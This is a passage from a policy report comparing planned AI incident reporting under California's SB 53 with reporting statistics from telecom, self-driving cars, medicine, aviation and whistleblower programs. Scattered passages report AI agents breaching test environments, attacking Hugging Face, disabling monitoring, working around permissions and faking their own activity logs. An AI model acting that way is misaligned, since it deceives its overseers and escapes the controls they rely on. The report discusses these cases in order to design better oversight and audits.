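Each country sets its own threshold for what companies must report. ENISA's *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (2021) sets a second one for what the authorities should pass on. They should include an outage if it affects a large enough share of a service's users in the country for long enough:

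| Outage lasts more than | Share of users affected is more than |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% |
| 2 hours | 10% |
| 4 hours | 5% |
| 6 hours | 2% |
| 8 hours | 1% |

They should also include any outage that adds up to at least one million lost user hours (users affected multiplied by hours without service), such as half a million people losing service for two hours. This rule excludes outages that last less than an hour or affect fewer than 25,000 connections. Smaller incidents can still qualify for other reasons, such as people being unable to call the emergency number or the network failing on election day.

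The second threshold can remove many incidents. In the guideline's example, one country's authority received 211 notifications in a year and passed on only some of them. By comparison, all the reporting countries together supplied 188 incidents for 2024.

The authority also assigns each incident a root cause, meaning whatever set it off:

- **Human errors** are mistakes in operating equipment or following procedures.
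- **System failures** are faults in hardware or software, and also flaws in manuals or policies.
- **Natural phenomena** include storms, floods and squirrels that cut cables.
- **Malicious actions** include sabotage, hacking and vandalism.

If the cause lay outside the company's direct control, the authority adds the label "third-party failure". When a road builder digs through a cable, for example, the incident counts as both a human error and a third-party failure. Some boundaries between categories are conventions. If a generator fails because the company left it out of the maintenance program, ENISA counts that as a system failure, although a person presumably made the mistake.

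### The 2024 totals and the trend

The 188 incidents in 2024 were the most so far, up from 156 in 2023, as Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, report. Together they cost 1,743 million user hours. The causes rank differently depending on whether one counts incidents or hours:

| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Share of hours | Hours per incident (millions) |
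|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% | 12.3 |

A regulator who saw only the number of incidents would concentrate on faulty equipment and software, and might overlook floods and storms.

Naydenov and colleagues conclude that networks are probably becoming more resilient, because the hours lost fell by more than half from 3,906 million in 2023 even though the number of incidents rose. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the whole improvement came from incidents involving faulty software changes, which accounted for 2,731 million lost hours in 2023 and about 524 million in 2024. Without them, the total rose slightly, from 1,175 million hours to about 1,220 million. A few disastrous updates may have made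 2023 look unusually bad.

The rise in the number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Naydenov and colleagues warn that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, so authorities now learn of incidents they would once have missed. The system also began to cover messaging and calling apps, which rose from 4 percent of incidents in 2021 to 23 percent in 2024. *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021* (Paganini, 2022) gives a total of 168 incidents for 2021. Incidents involving these apps therefore rose from roughly 7 in 2021 to roughly 40 in 2024, while the total grew by only 20. The wider coverage could explain the entire increase, although some of these incidents also affected other services and might have qualified anyway.

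Outsiders have trouble correcting mistakes in pooled figures. The 2024 report gives the number of third-party failures in 2023 as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the rise to 65 was either 25 percent or 71 percent. In ENISA's public data for all sectors, 34 minor incidents in 2019 lasted a combined 8.3 million hours, or almost 950 years. Somebody probably entered a duration wrongly, but a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which incident it belongs to.

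User hours lost measure harm but not exposure, so to get a rate, they must be divided by the hours of service people should have had. If each of the EU's roughly 450 million people had one connection, they should have had about 3.9 trillion hours of service in a year. The loss in 2024 was about 0.04 percent of that, or a little under four hours per person. Unlike the count of 188 incidents, this rate could be compared fairly with that of a smaller country or a year with fewer users.

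### What regulators do with the telecom reports

National authorities make the clearest use of incident reports. The guideline describes three authorities in unnamed countries. The first intervenes after large incidents or when one company has repeated serious ones. The second looks for common causes and underperforming companies, and intervenes when companies fail to improve. The third also shares anonymized statistics with the industry and sets up working groups on frequent or damaging types of incident. All three rely on notifications that name the company. ENISA intends the European totals for broader purposes, such as checking whether security measures work and designing realistic emergency exercises.

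Otmar Lendl, of Austria's computer emergency response team, doubts that the totals are good enough even for that. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), he considers ENISA's statistics for all sectors unfit for decision-making. In those statistics, malicious actions suddenly overtook system failures in 2025, and ENISA didn't explain why. Attacks may have increased, but countries were also bringing in NIS2, a new EU cybersecurity law, at different times, which may have changed which incidents they reported. A small country with low reporting thresholds could also outweigh several large ones in the total.

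He suggests two remedies that would keep the countries anonymous. ENISA could show how reports per head and root causes vary among countries, and it could line up the countries' figures by the month each started applying the new law. Both would work for AI incidents too. If New York's total jumps in its office's first year, readers should compare it with California's first year under SB 53, not with California's figure for the same calendar year.

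NIS2 replaced the EU's telecom reporting rules in October 2024. EU countries must now send ENISA anonymized summaries every three months, and ENISA reports its findings every six months. California's agencies will publish their reports once a year.

### Which crashes companies must report to NHTSA

Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required the manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order to submit crash reports. The order treats automated driving systems differently from Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must pay attention throughout.

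A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the report is due within five days if any of the following happened:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment;
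- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle had to be towed away, if the crash involved a vehicle with an automated driving system.

Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. These include any crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage, and some with less damage, such as those involving no other vehicle.

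Most of these triggers, such as an air bag deployment, require no interpretation, whereas under SB 53 a company must judge whether deception by its model demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. NHTSA also gives companies less room to wait for certainty, because a customer's complaint or a news story starts the five-day reporting period even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA's maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

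The public can download the records, which NHTSA updates monthly. A company can request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA also assigns a shared number to reports that appear to concern the same crash. A similar number would prevent the double counting in the Lyon example.

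The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 added the damage threshold for minor crashes and usually requires only one company to report each crash. It also removed fields that NHTSA did not consider critical to safety, and companies no longer have to update reports at fixed intervals when they have learned nothing new. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, finds that the order kept its basic structure but became significantly easier to comply with. Crash counts from before and after the amendment use different definitions, so any fall in late 2025 might be due to the new threshold and the removal of duplicates.

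One of the changes ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even if they had nothing to declare. Companies now file only after a reportable crash. If a company files nothing one month, NHTSA can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report one, unless the agency learns of a crash in some other way. SB 53 also does not require companies to report that they had no incidents.

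The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to make it permanent through a regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports supports keeping the reports for another three years.

### Twice the crashes, half the rate

NHTSA uses the reports to choose crashes for follow-up, which can lead to investigations and recalls, but it warns against using the reports to rank companies. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page that accompanies the data, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Some companies also receive detailed data from their vehicles moments after a crash, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains, perhaps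 weeks later. A company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles driven, and company B reports 20 crashes in 5 million. A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 4, so A's crash rate was half of B's, even though its crash count alone makes it look twice as dangerous.

That still does not settle which company has the safer technology, because a mile on a freeway is not the same as a mile in a city center. Suppose the crashes and miles divide like this:

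| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 18 crashes in 18 million miles (1.0 per million) | 1 crash in 2 million miles (0.5 per million) |
| City | 22 crashes in 2 million miles (11.0 per million) | 19 crashes in 3 million miles (6.3 per million) |
| Total | 40 crashes in 20 million miles (2.0 per million) | 20 crashes in 5 million miles (4.0 per million) |

B now has the lower rate both on freeways and in cities. Its overall rate is higher only because it does most of its driving in cities, where crashes are more common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The ranking has changed twice without any change in the crashes. A regulator would need the miles driven on each type of road to rank them correctly, and NHTSA does not collect even total miles.

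### California's disengagement reports

California does collect mileage from companies that test automated vehicles on its roads. Each year, they tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles how many miles they drove in automated mode and report each disengagement, when automated driving ended because the system detected a failure or the test driver had to take over for safety. The department publishes the reports by company, and journalists used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

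In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu averaged about 18,000 miles per disengagement, compared with about 13,200 for Waymo. But Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles, while Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles with six disengagements, so three more disengagements would have put Baidu's average below Waymo's.

Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, criticized the measure in a January 2020 post called "The Disengagement Myth", and Waymo also said the measure revealed little about its cars' ability. A company that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that drives the same easy route every day. Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had raised a more serious problem in 2018. The measure can reward dangerous behavior, because a company can improve its score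 by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over. Cruise and Waymo had a commercial interest in how people judged their cars, but both ranked near the top, so their criticism was not just an excuse for bad results.

The reports also cover only testing, so once a company's cars are good enough for commercial service, the figures exclude the miles they drive in that service. In April 2025, the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road.

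A similar measure for AI would have the same flaw. If a state counted how often staff shut down an agent that was behaving strangely, companies could lower the number by leaving those agents running.

### What to divide AI incidents by

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish any measure of exposure, such as agent hours, training runs, users or computing used. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the choice of measure matters. If the roughly 700 agents involved had all run continuously for the five days from 9 to 13 July, they would have logged 84,000 agent hours. The same attack was one incident in one test. It was unrelated to the number of users, and it would not fit a rate per training run because it happened in an evaluation.

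Agent hours are the closest equivalent to miles driven, and they are probably the best measure of activity for losses of control. But they don't show what the agents were doing. Suppose a company's agents spend 10 million hours answering customers' questions and 100,000 hours in hacking tests, and the company loses control five times, always in the tests. The overall rate is about 0.5 per million hours, while the rate in the tests is 50 per million. The company could lower its overall rate further just by adding more customer service. Agent hours also don't account for speed, since a faster model can take far more actions in the same time. Regulators would need to count hours separately for agents with access to the internet or critical systems, just as they would need to separate city miles from freeway miles.

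Training runs are easier to count, and they suit incidents that happen during training. However, a run that lasts months would count the same as an afternoon of fine-tuning. A developer may also do only a few large runs a year, so a single incident would change the rate greatly.

Regulators can tell from the number of users how many people could misuse a model or suffer from its mistakes. But that number leaves out everything that happens inside the company, including the tests that led to several of the 2026 intrusions. Someone who asks for a recipe and a business customer that runs thousands of agents from one account also each count as one user.

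Computing used is a practical measure of activity because companies pay for it and already track it closely. But the measure can mislead as models become more efficient. If a new model does the same tasks with half the computing and causes the same number of incidents, the rate per unit of computing doubles although nothing has become more dangerous. The figure also combines training with use, and chatbots with agents, unless the company breaks it down.

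None of the four suits the theft of a model's weights, because that risk depends more on how many copies exist, how long the company keeps them and how many people can access them.

Regulators would have to collect the exposure measure from every developer, including those with no incidents. If Cal OES added a question about agent hours to its incident form, only companies that reported incidents would answer it, and the rate would come out too high. The regular summaries of risk from internal use would be a better place to ask, since all large developers must send them.

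Companies may object that their agent hours are a trade secret. Cal OES could then publish one rate for the whole industry, but that could hide which company most needs attention. If an industry has two developers, one with a single incident in 9 million agent hours and the other with nine incidents in 1 million, the industry's rate is 1 per million, while the second developer's is 9 per million.

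## Medical devices and drugs: how much goes unreported, and what summaries can hide

Dividing incidents by miles or agent hours gives a misleading rate if most incidents are never counted. Medical researchers have measured the share that goes unreported and often found it to be more than 80 percent. They searched patient records for harm, then checked how much of it also appeared in the reporting systems. This method works because patient records describe what happened whether or not anyone files an incident report.

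### Reactions to drugs

In many countries, doctors can report suspected side effects of drugs to a local or national authority. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for such reactions and compared the results with the official reports. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Across that range, ten reports could represent anywhere from about 56 to 500 reactions.

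Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported fell from 95 percent for all reactions to 80 percent for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95 percent for serious reactions. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, shows how much reporting rates can vary. Only 4 percent of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring program, while staff at one Australian center had reported 71.6 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. Policymakers therefore can't assume that AI companies will report an incident just because it is severe.

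### Harm in hospitals

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients. In the most thorough, nurses and pharmacists searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or an order to stop a medication, and investigated each one. A doctor then approved their findings. This method found 354 harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

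The combined total was 393, the sum of the three figures, so the chart reviewers apparently missed 39 events, which makes the comparison good but imperfect. The three hospitals were also unusual, since the researchers chose large referral centers with established safety programs. Such hospitals may be better than others at spotting harm, but they also treat more complicated cases.

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) instead examined the records of a random national sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. After a first screening, doctors read 420 cases closely and identified 302 harmful events. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these, and their internal incident systems had captured 40, or 14 percent.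 Of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported 2. The true reporting rates may be a little higher, since the hospitals were answering two years later and some may have worried about liability.

Hospital administrators thought staff had not seen most of the unreported events as reportable. Often no one had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of infection. Engineers at an AI company could develop the same habit. They would probably report an agent that destroyed a customer's data, but might stop noticing if agents worked around their permissions every week.

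Reports to state governments, the closest parallel to SB 53, were even rarer than these internal reports. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* followed up on the same patients and estimated that states required hospitals to report 12 percent of the events, but that hospitals reported only 1 percent. In the sample, the rules required 35 reports and hospitals made 3. Most of the unreported events were also missing from the hospitals' own systems, so the main problem was that hospitals hadn't identified them.

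A newer study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), traced 299 patient harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had identified 94 of these events and were required to report 15 of them to a federal program or a state, but they reported only 5. States received 1 of the 8 reports due to them, and 2 of the 7 missing reports concerned events that had contributed to a patient's death.

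Fifteen events is a small sample for estimating a national rate. If they were a simple random sample, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 percent. The sample still helps explain why events go unreported. Some hospitals misread the definition. One thought a patient had arrived with an infection that had developed more than three days after admission. It made this mistake even though hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments for failing to report such infections. SB 53's deception clause is far easier to misread than that definition.

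The table shows what share of the known events each reporting system contained.

| What the researchers checked | How they found the events | Events | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions in 12 countries | Intensive monitoring | Varies by study | 6% (median) |
| Voluntary reports at three US hospitals | Charts and discharge codes, 795 patients | 393 | 1% |
| Internal reports at US hospitals, 2008 | Medical records, 780 patients | 293 | 14% |
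| Reports that states required, 2008 | Same records | 35 | 9% at most |
| Required reports on events hospitals had captured, 2018 | Medical records, 770 patients | 15 | 33% |

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of its studies, includes similar results from outside hospitals. In 2025, OIG found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in the hospital. Such falls are hard to miss, and the hospital keeps its own record of them.

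### What could replace the medical chart

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a patient's chart is its activity log, which records the commands it ran and the addresses it contacted. An outside auditor could use these logs much as the nurses used charts. Software would search them for triggers, such as a disabled monitor, an unfamiliar login or a connection from a closed test environment to the internet. Engineers would read the flagged sessions and decide which were real incidents. The auditor could then check how many of those incidents the company had noticed and how many it had reported.

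The search would have to be much larger than in medicine. About a quarter of the Medicare patients suffered harm, so a sample of under 800 was enough. If one agent session in 10,000 involved a serious loss of control, a random sample of 780 sessions would have only a 7.5 percent chance of including at least one. An auditor would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Having software scan all the logs and people read only what it flags would be more practical.

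AI agents can also fake their own logs, whereas patients don't write their own medical charts. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs during the July attack. An auditor would therefore want records that the agents cannot reach, such as a cloud provider's network data or the logs of the organization under attack. Hugging Face's records served this purpose in July, though only by chance.

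The auditor must also be free to choose which records to read. The 18-day period that OpenAI let METR examine may be enough to reconstruct one attack, but an auditor can learn little from it about the rest of the year. Illinois requires yearly audits but does not require auditors to compare logs with incident reports.

### The FDA's hidden summaries

Even when companies report problems, the public may not find out. Makers of medical devices send reports of injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them individually in a database called MAUDE. In the 1990s, about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports each month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, called the work "mind-numbing" in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation.

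The FDA responded with alternative summary reporting, which began in 1997. A manufacturer could ask for an exemption from filing separate public reports on well-known problems with a particular device. If exempted, it instead sent the agency a regular spreadsheet, which staff could scan for new problems or sudden increases. The program excluded deaths, except in limited circumstances, according to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019).

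At first the exemptions covered only a few devices, and the FDA published the list. The program later grew to about 100 devices, and the list was no longer public. KFF Health News found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. Robert Califf, a deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the program.

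Doctors who searched MAUDE could miss widely reported problems, as happened with surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. If a stapler fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen one jam during an operation, searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

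The FDA ended the exemption for staplers in February 2019. Its commissioner at first had no immediate plans to release the hidden reports on other devices. According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, the agency told a panel of advisers that spring that it had received nearly 110,000 reports of stapler malfunctions or injuries from 2011 through 2018. More than 56,000 of those reports had never been public. The panel recommended a higher risk category for staplers, which were then in the lowest, along with bandages and tongue depressors.

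In June 2019 the FDA closed the program, revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers and posted two decades of data. The release contained 5.7 million reports, according to KFF Health News, while MedTech Dive gives more than six million for the whole program. The FDA later reclassified staplers to increase oversight and, in October 2021, issued new guidance on using them safely.

The comparison of 84 reports with nearly 10,000 suggests that MAUDE held fewer reports than it did. The figures given to the panel imply that about 54,000 reports were public over eight years, but they combine staplers with staples, which experts told KFF Health News were two names for the same problem. Poorly chosen categories can hide a problem almost as well as secrecy. Many of the public reports were probably filed under "staples", where a surgeon searching for staplers would not have seen them.

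Jeff Shuren, who headed the FDA's device center, defended the program's purpose in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, writing that it let staff concentrate on new and less understood risks. That is a good reason to accept summaries, but not to keep them from doctors. The FDA had the stapler figures all along and left the devices in the lowest-risk category until outsiders learned of the figures. The timing suggests that public attention contributed to the change, although the agency might have acted anyway.

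Other exemptions let manufacturers report many events in one filing, so a count of filings would have understated the number of events. A maker of pelvic mesh attached up to 1,175 injury reports to a single filing, and one filing on a heart device covered 347 deaths. SB 53 does not specify whether a series of related events counts as one incident or several. If a developer described ten similar losses of control in a single report, Cal OES could count them as one incident or ten.

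The FDA still accepts some summaries, but it has made them easier to recognize. The successor program covers only malfunctions, not deaths or serious injuries, and its summaries appear in the MAUDE database. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* explains that MAUDE now has separate fields for the number of events in a report and for the exemption that allowed the report.

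### More reports without more harm

A rule change can suddenly increase the number of public reports. Medtronic, the leading maker of surgical staplers, publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staples in 2015. In 2018, after its exemption had ended, it reported 11,000. Nobody measured whether patients suffered more harm, but moving existing reports from the hidden database to the public one could explain most of the increase.

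In the hospital studies, researchers measured the harm itself and found 302 harmful events among 780 patients in 2008 and 299 among 770 in 2018, practically the same rate. Hospitals had captured 40 of the 2008 events and 94 of the 2018 events. Someone who saw only the hospitals' totals would have thought that harm had more than doubled. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition of "captured". Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals found most of the 94 through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring, while the earlier study concentrated on incident reports.

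Publicity and lawsuits have a similar effect, because they prompt people to look for old events and recognize them. In 2017, eight makers of pelvic mesh sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports based on claims in lawsuits. A manufacturer of surgical robots reported about 1,400 such injuries at once, some dating back to 2004. If an agency counted injuries by filing date, harm that had built up over years would look like a sudden increase.

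Something similar happened in AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for breaches in its own past tests. The number of known breaches rose by three, but all three had already happened. Cal OES will count incidents by when it reviews them, so if many old incidents were discovered at once, they would raise the total for the year they were reviewed rather than the year they happened. The total would also rise if California adopted the wider definition that its agencies recommended in November.

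Publicity can also make companies report less. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of its losses of control as evidence against the company, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a system designed to overcome that fear. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of close calls in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

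Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that identifies the people involved. They publish many of the accounts in a searchable database and send alerts about urgent hazards.

People who report also get limited immunity. If someone unintentionally breaks a flight rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their license. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or lack of competence. It also does not cover people whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

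NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some people have stronger reasons to do it than others. A pilot who strayed from the assigned altitude and knows that the controllers saw it wants the immunity that comes with reporting, while one who found a chart confusing gains nothing by reporting it. NASA considers the count only a minimum. If 50 pilots report a problem, it probably happened at least 50 times.

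The reports are still useful for finding hazards, because a single clear account of a misleading chart may be enough to get it corrected. NASA removes the names and publishes the accounts, while California's Cal OES will publish totals and may leave out most of the detail. An engineer at another AI company could learn more from one anonymous account of how an agent disabled its monitoring than from a count of two deceptions that year. Developers that report under SB 53 also get no immunity.

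### Thousands of hospitals, a handful of developers

None of the medical percentages can be applied directly to AI, partly because there are so few frontier developers. Thousands of American hospitals treat Medicare patients, so one hospital that changes its policy barely affects the national reporting rate. A single frontier developer can determine most of the result. Suppose five developers have 20 reportable incidents each year, 12 of them at one company. If that company reports none and the others report everything, the total is 8. If it reports all of them the next year, the total rises to 20, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

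The small number also makes NASA's method harder to copy. Tens of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so an account without names rarely reveals who wrote it. But an account of an unreleased model escaping from a test might narrow the source to two or three companies, and perhaps to one team.

However, it also makes a complete check possible. The inspector general sampled 780 of about a million Medicare patients discharged in a single month because nobody could have read all the charts. Auditors could search every frontier developer's logs and calculate a reporting rate for each.

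## What older whistleblower statistics show

Auditors can search an AI company's logs for incidents that nobody reported, but they can't use logs to identify employees who saw a danger and kept quiet. The most useful comparison for California's yearly report on employee disclosures is with the figures that American financial and nuclear regulators and dozens of British regulators have published for years. Their reports show that readers can learn little from the number of disclosures without knowing who made them, what they were about and what the regulator found.

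### Two people and 14,000 tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, must reward people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The reward is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received 24,980 tips, twice as many as in 2022. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that, according to the SEC's report, two people filed more than 14,000 of them, or at least 56 percent. The same two had filed nearly 7,000 in 2023, which the SEC did not mention in that year's report. NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines, calculates in *Two individuals distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower report* that the pair averaged roughly 28 tips a day over the two years.

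The next edition, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), attributes about 12,000 more tips to two individuals. The table separates their tips from everyone else's. The SEC has not published a count of their tips for 2022, so the table uses an assumed count of zero for that year.

| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips from two people | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
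| 2022 | 12,322 | None known | 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The 2023 report showed 49 percent growth in tips, and readers at the time could not have known that two people accounted for all of it. Between 2022 and 2024, the total doubled while tips from everyone else fell by about 11 percent. In 2025 the total was misleading in the opposite way, rising by only 8 percent while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

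The breakdown by subject may be distorted too. Whistleblowers choose the category themselves, and in 2025 the two most common were market manipulation (28 percent) and offering fraud (27 percent), which concerns the sale of investments. If the breakdown covers every tip and the two people filed all of theirs in these two categories, they sent about four-fifths of the roughly 14,850 tips there. The SEC doesn't say what their tips were about, or how many were useful.

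California's total could have the same problem. Readers won't know whether ten reports came from ten engineers or one unless the Attorney General also gives the number of people who reported.

### What the awards do

It is hard to tell from the SEC's figures whether paying for information brings in better tips. In fiscal year 2024 the agency awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The next year it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to under $1.3 million. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warning that people will be less likely to speak up if the SEC keeps denying awards.

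Tips from people other than the two frequent filers rose that year, but this does not refute the warning, because people who came forward in 2025 may have been responding to the large awards of earlier years. The yearly award total also depends on a few big cases. In 2025, one award of about $12 million made up roughly a fifth of the total. The SEC also offers awards to everyone eligible, so its figures include no comparable group of people who had no prospect of payment.

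The program's drawbacks are easier to see. In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the program for frivolous claims. The rules also encourage people to hurry, because the SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long, as it did eight times that year.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award. The SEC pays them a share of the fines that result from their tips. If California copied that model, it would pay nothing for warnings about a grave danger that breaks no rule, which SB 53 newly protects, because there would be no fine to share.

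### Why nuclear plants are the closest comparison

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates an industry much more like frontier AI. A limited number of companies run reactors at fewer than 60 sites, the hazards are technical, and so few people understand a particular system that a manager could guess which of them complained. The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* web page lists editions back to 1999.

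The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the latest edition found by 4 December 2026, covers 261 allegations, down from 268 in 2023. An allegation is an unverified claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity the NRC regulates. One allegation can contain several concerns, and the number of concerns fell by 12 percent while the number of allegations fell by 3 percent.

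The report's main purpose is to find workplaces where staff are afraid to speak, which the NRC calls "chilled". The NRC reasons that workers who trust their managers will usually take a problem to them, so many complaints to the government from one site may mean that staff do not dare to raise problems internally. For this purpose it counts only allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources. It leaves out companies' reports about themselves because these are not evidence of whether staff are afraid. In 2024 companies supplied 48 percent of all concerns about deliberate or careless violations.

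Bigger sites naturally produce more allegations, so the NRC compares each site with the median site and allows more for a larger workforce. The median in 2024 was three allegations, which gives these thresholds:

| Type of site | Multiple of the median to exceed | Allegations needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 10 |
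| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 14 |

Workforce size serves here as a rough measure of exposure. For example, at Vogtle in Georgia, the site of two new reactors, workers made 38 allegations in 2021 and 28 in 2022, but only 5 in 2023, the year the second reactor began operating. Much of the fall probably reflects the end of a huge construction project. The NRC says it takes temporary increases in a site's workforce into account.

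### Two plants with a sudden rise

Two sites passed the thresholds in 2024. At Saint Lucie in Florida, allegations from onsite sources rose from 4 to 20, and at Quad Cities in Illinois from 3 to 11. The NRC sent inspectors to both sites, and the inspectors reached opposite conclusions.

At Saint Lucie, ten of the concerns were about a chilled workplace, and most of the plant's concerns involved the operations department. One team of inspectors interviewed 12 people from four other departments. The interviewees felt free to raise concerns, although most hesitated to use the company's own program for raising them. A separate team spoke to about 75 people in operations and concluded that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command. If the NRC had relied only on the first 12 interviews, it would have missed the problem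 in operations.

At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the work environment adequate. Only one allegation had described a chilled workplace, and it was anonymous and too vague to evaluate.

So the NRC could use a high count to decide where to look, but not to predict what it would find. A low count is also ambiguous. According to NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*, Saint Lucie fell back to 2 allegations in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026. The workplace may have recovered, or staff may have stopped complaining. A follow-up inspection in March 2025 favors recovery. It involved 29 people, most of them from operations, and found no new problems.

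California could not copy this method unchanged. If most frontier developers have no disclosures in a year, the median and any multiple of it are zero, so a single disclosure would mark a company as suspicious. The NRC avoids this problem because it accepts complaints about any impropriety, however small, whereas a covered employee's disclosure in California must concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The NRC can also send inspectors to interview 179 people when a count looks unusual, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no standing team of inspectors.

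### Protecting sources where few people work

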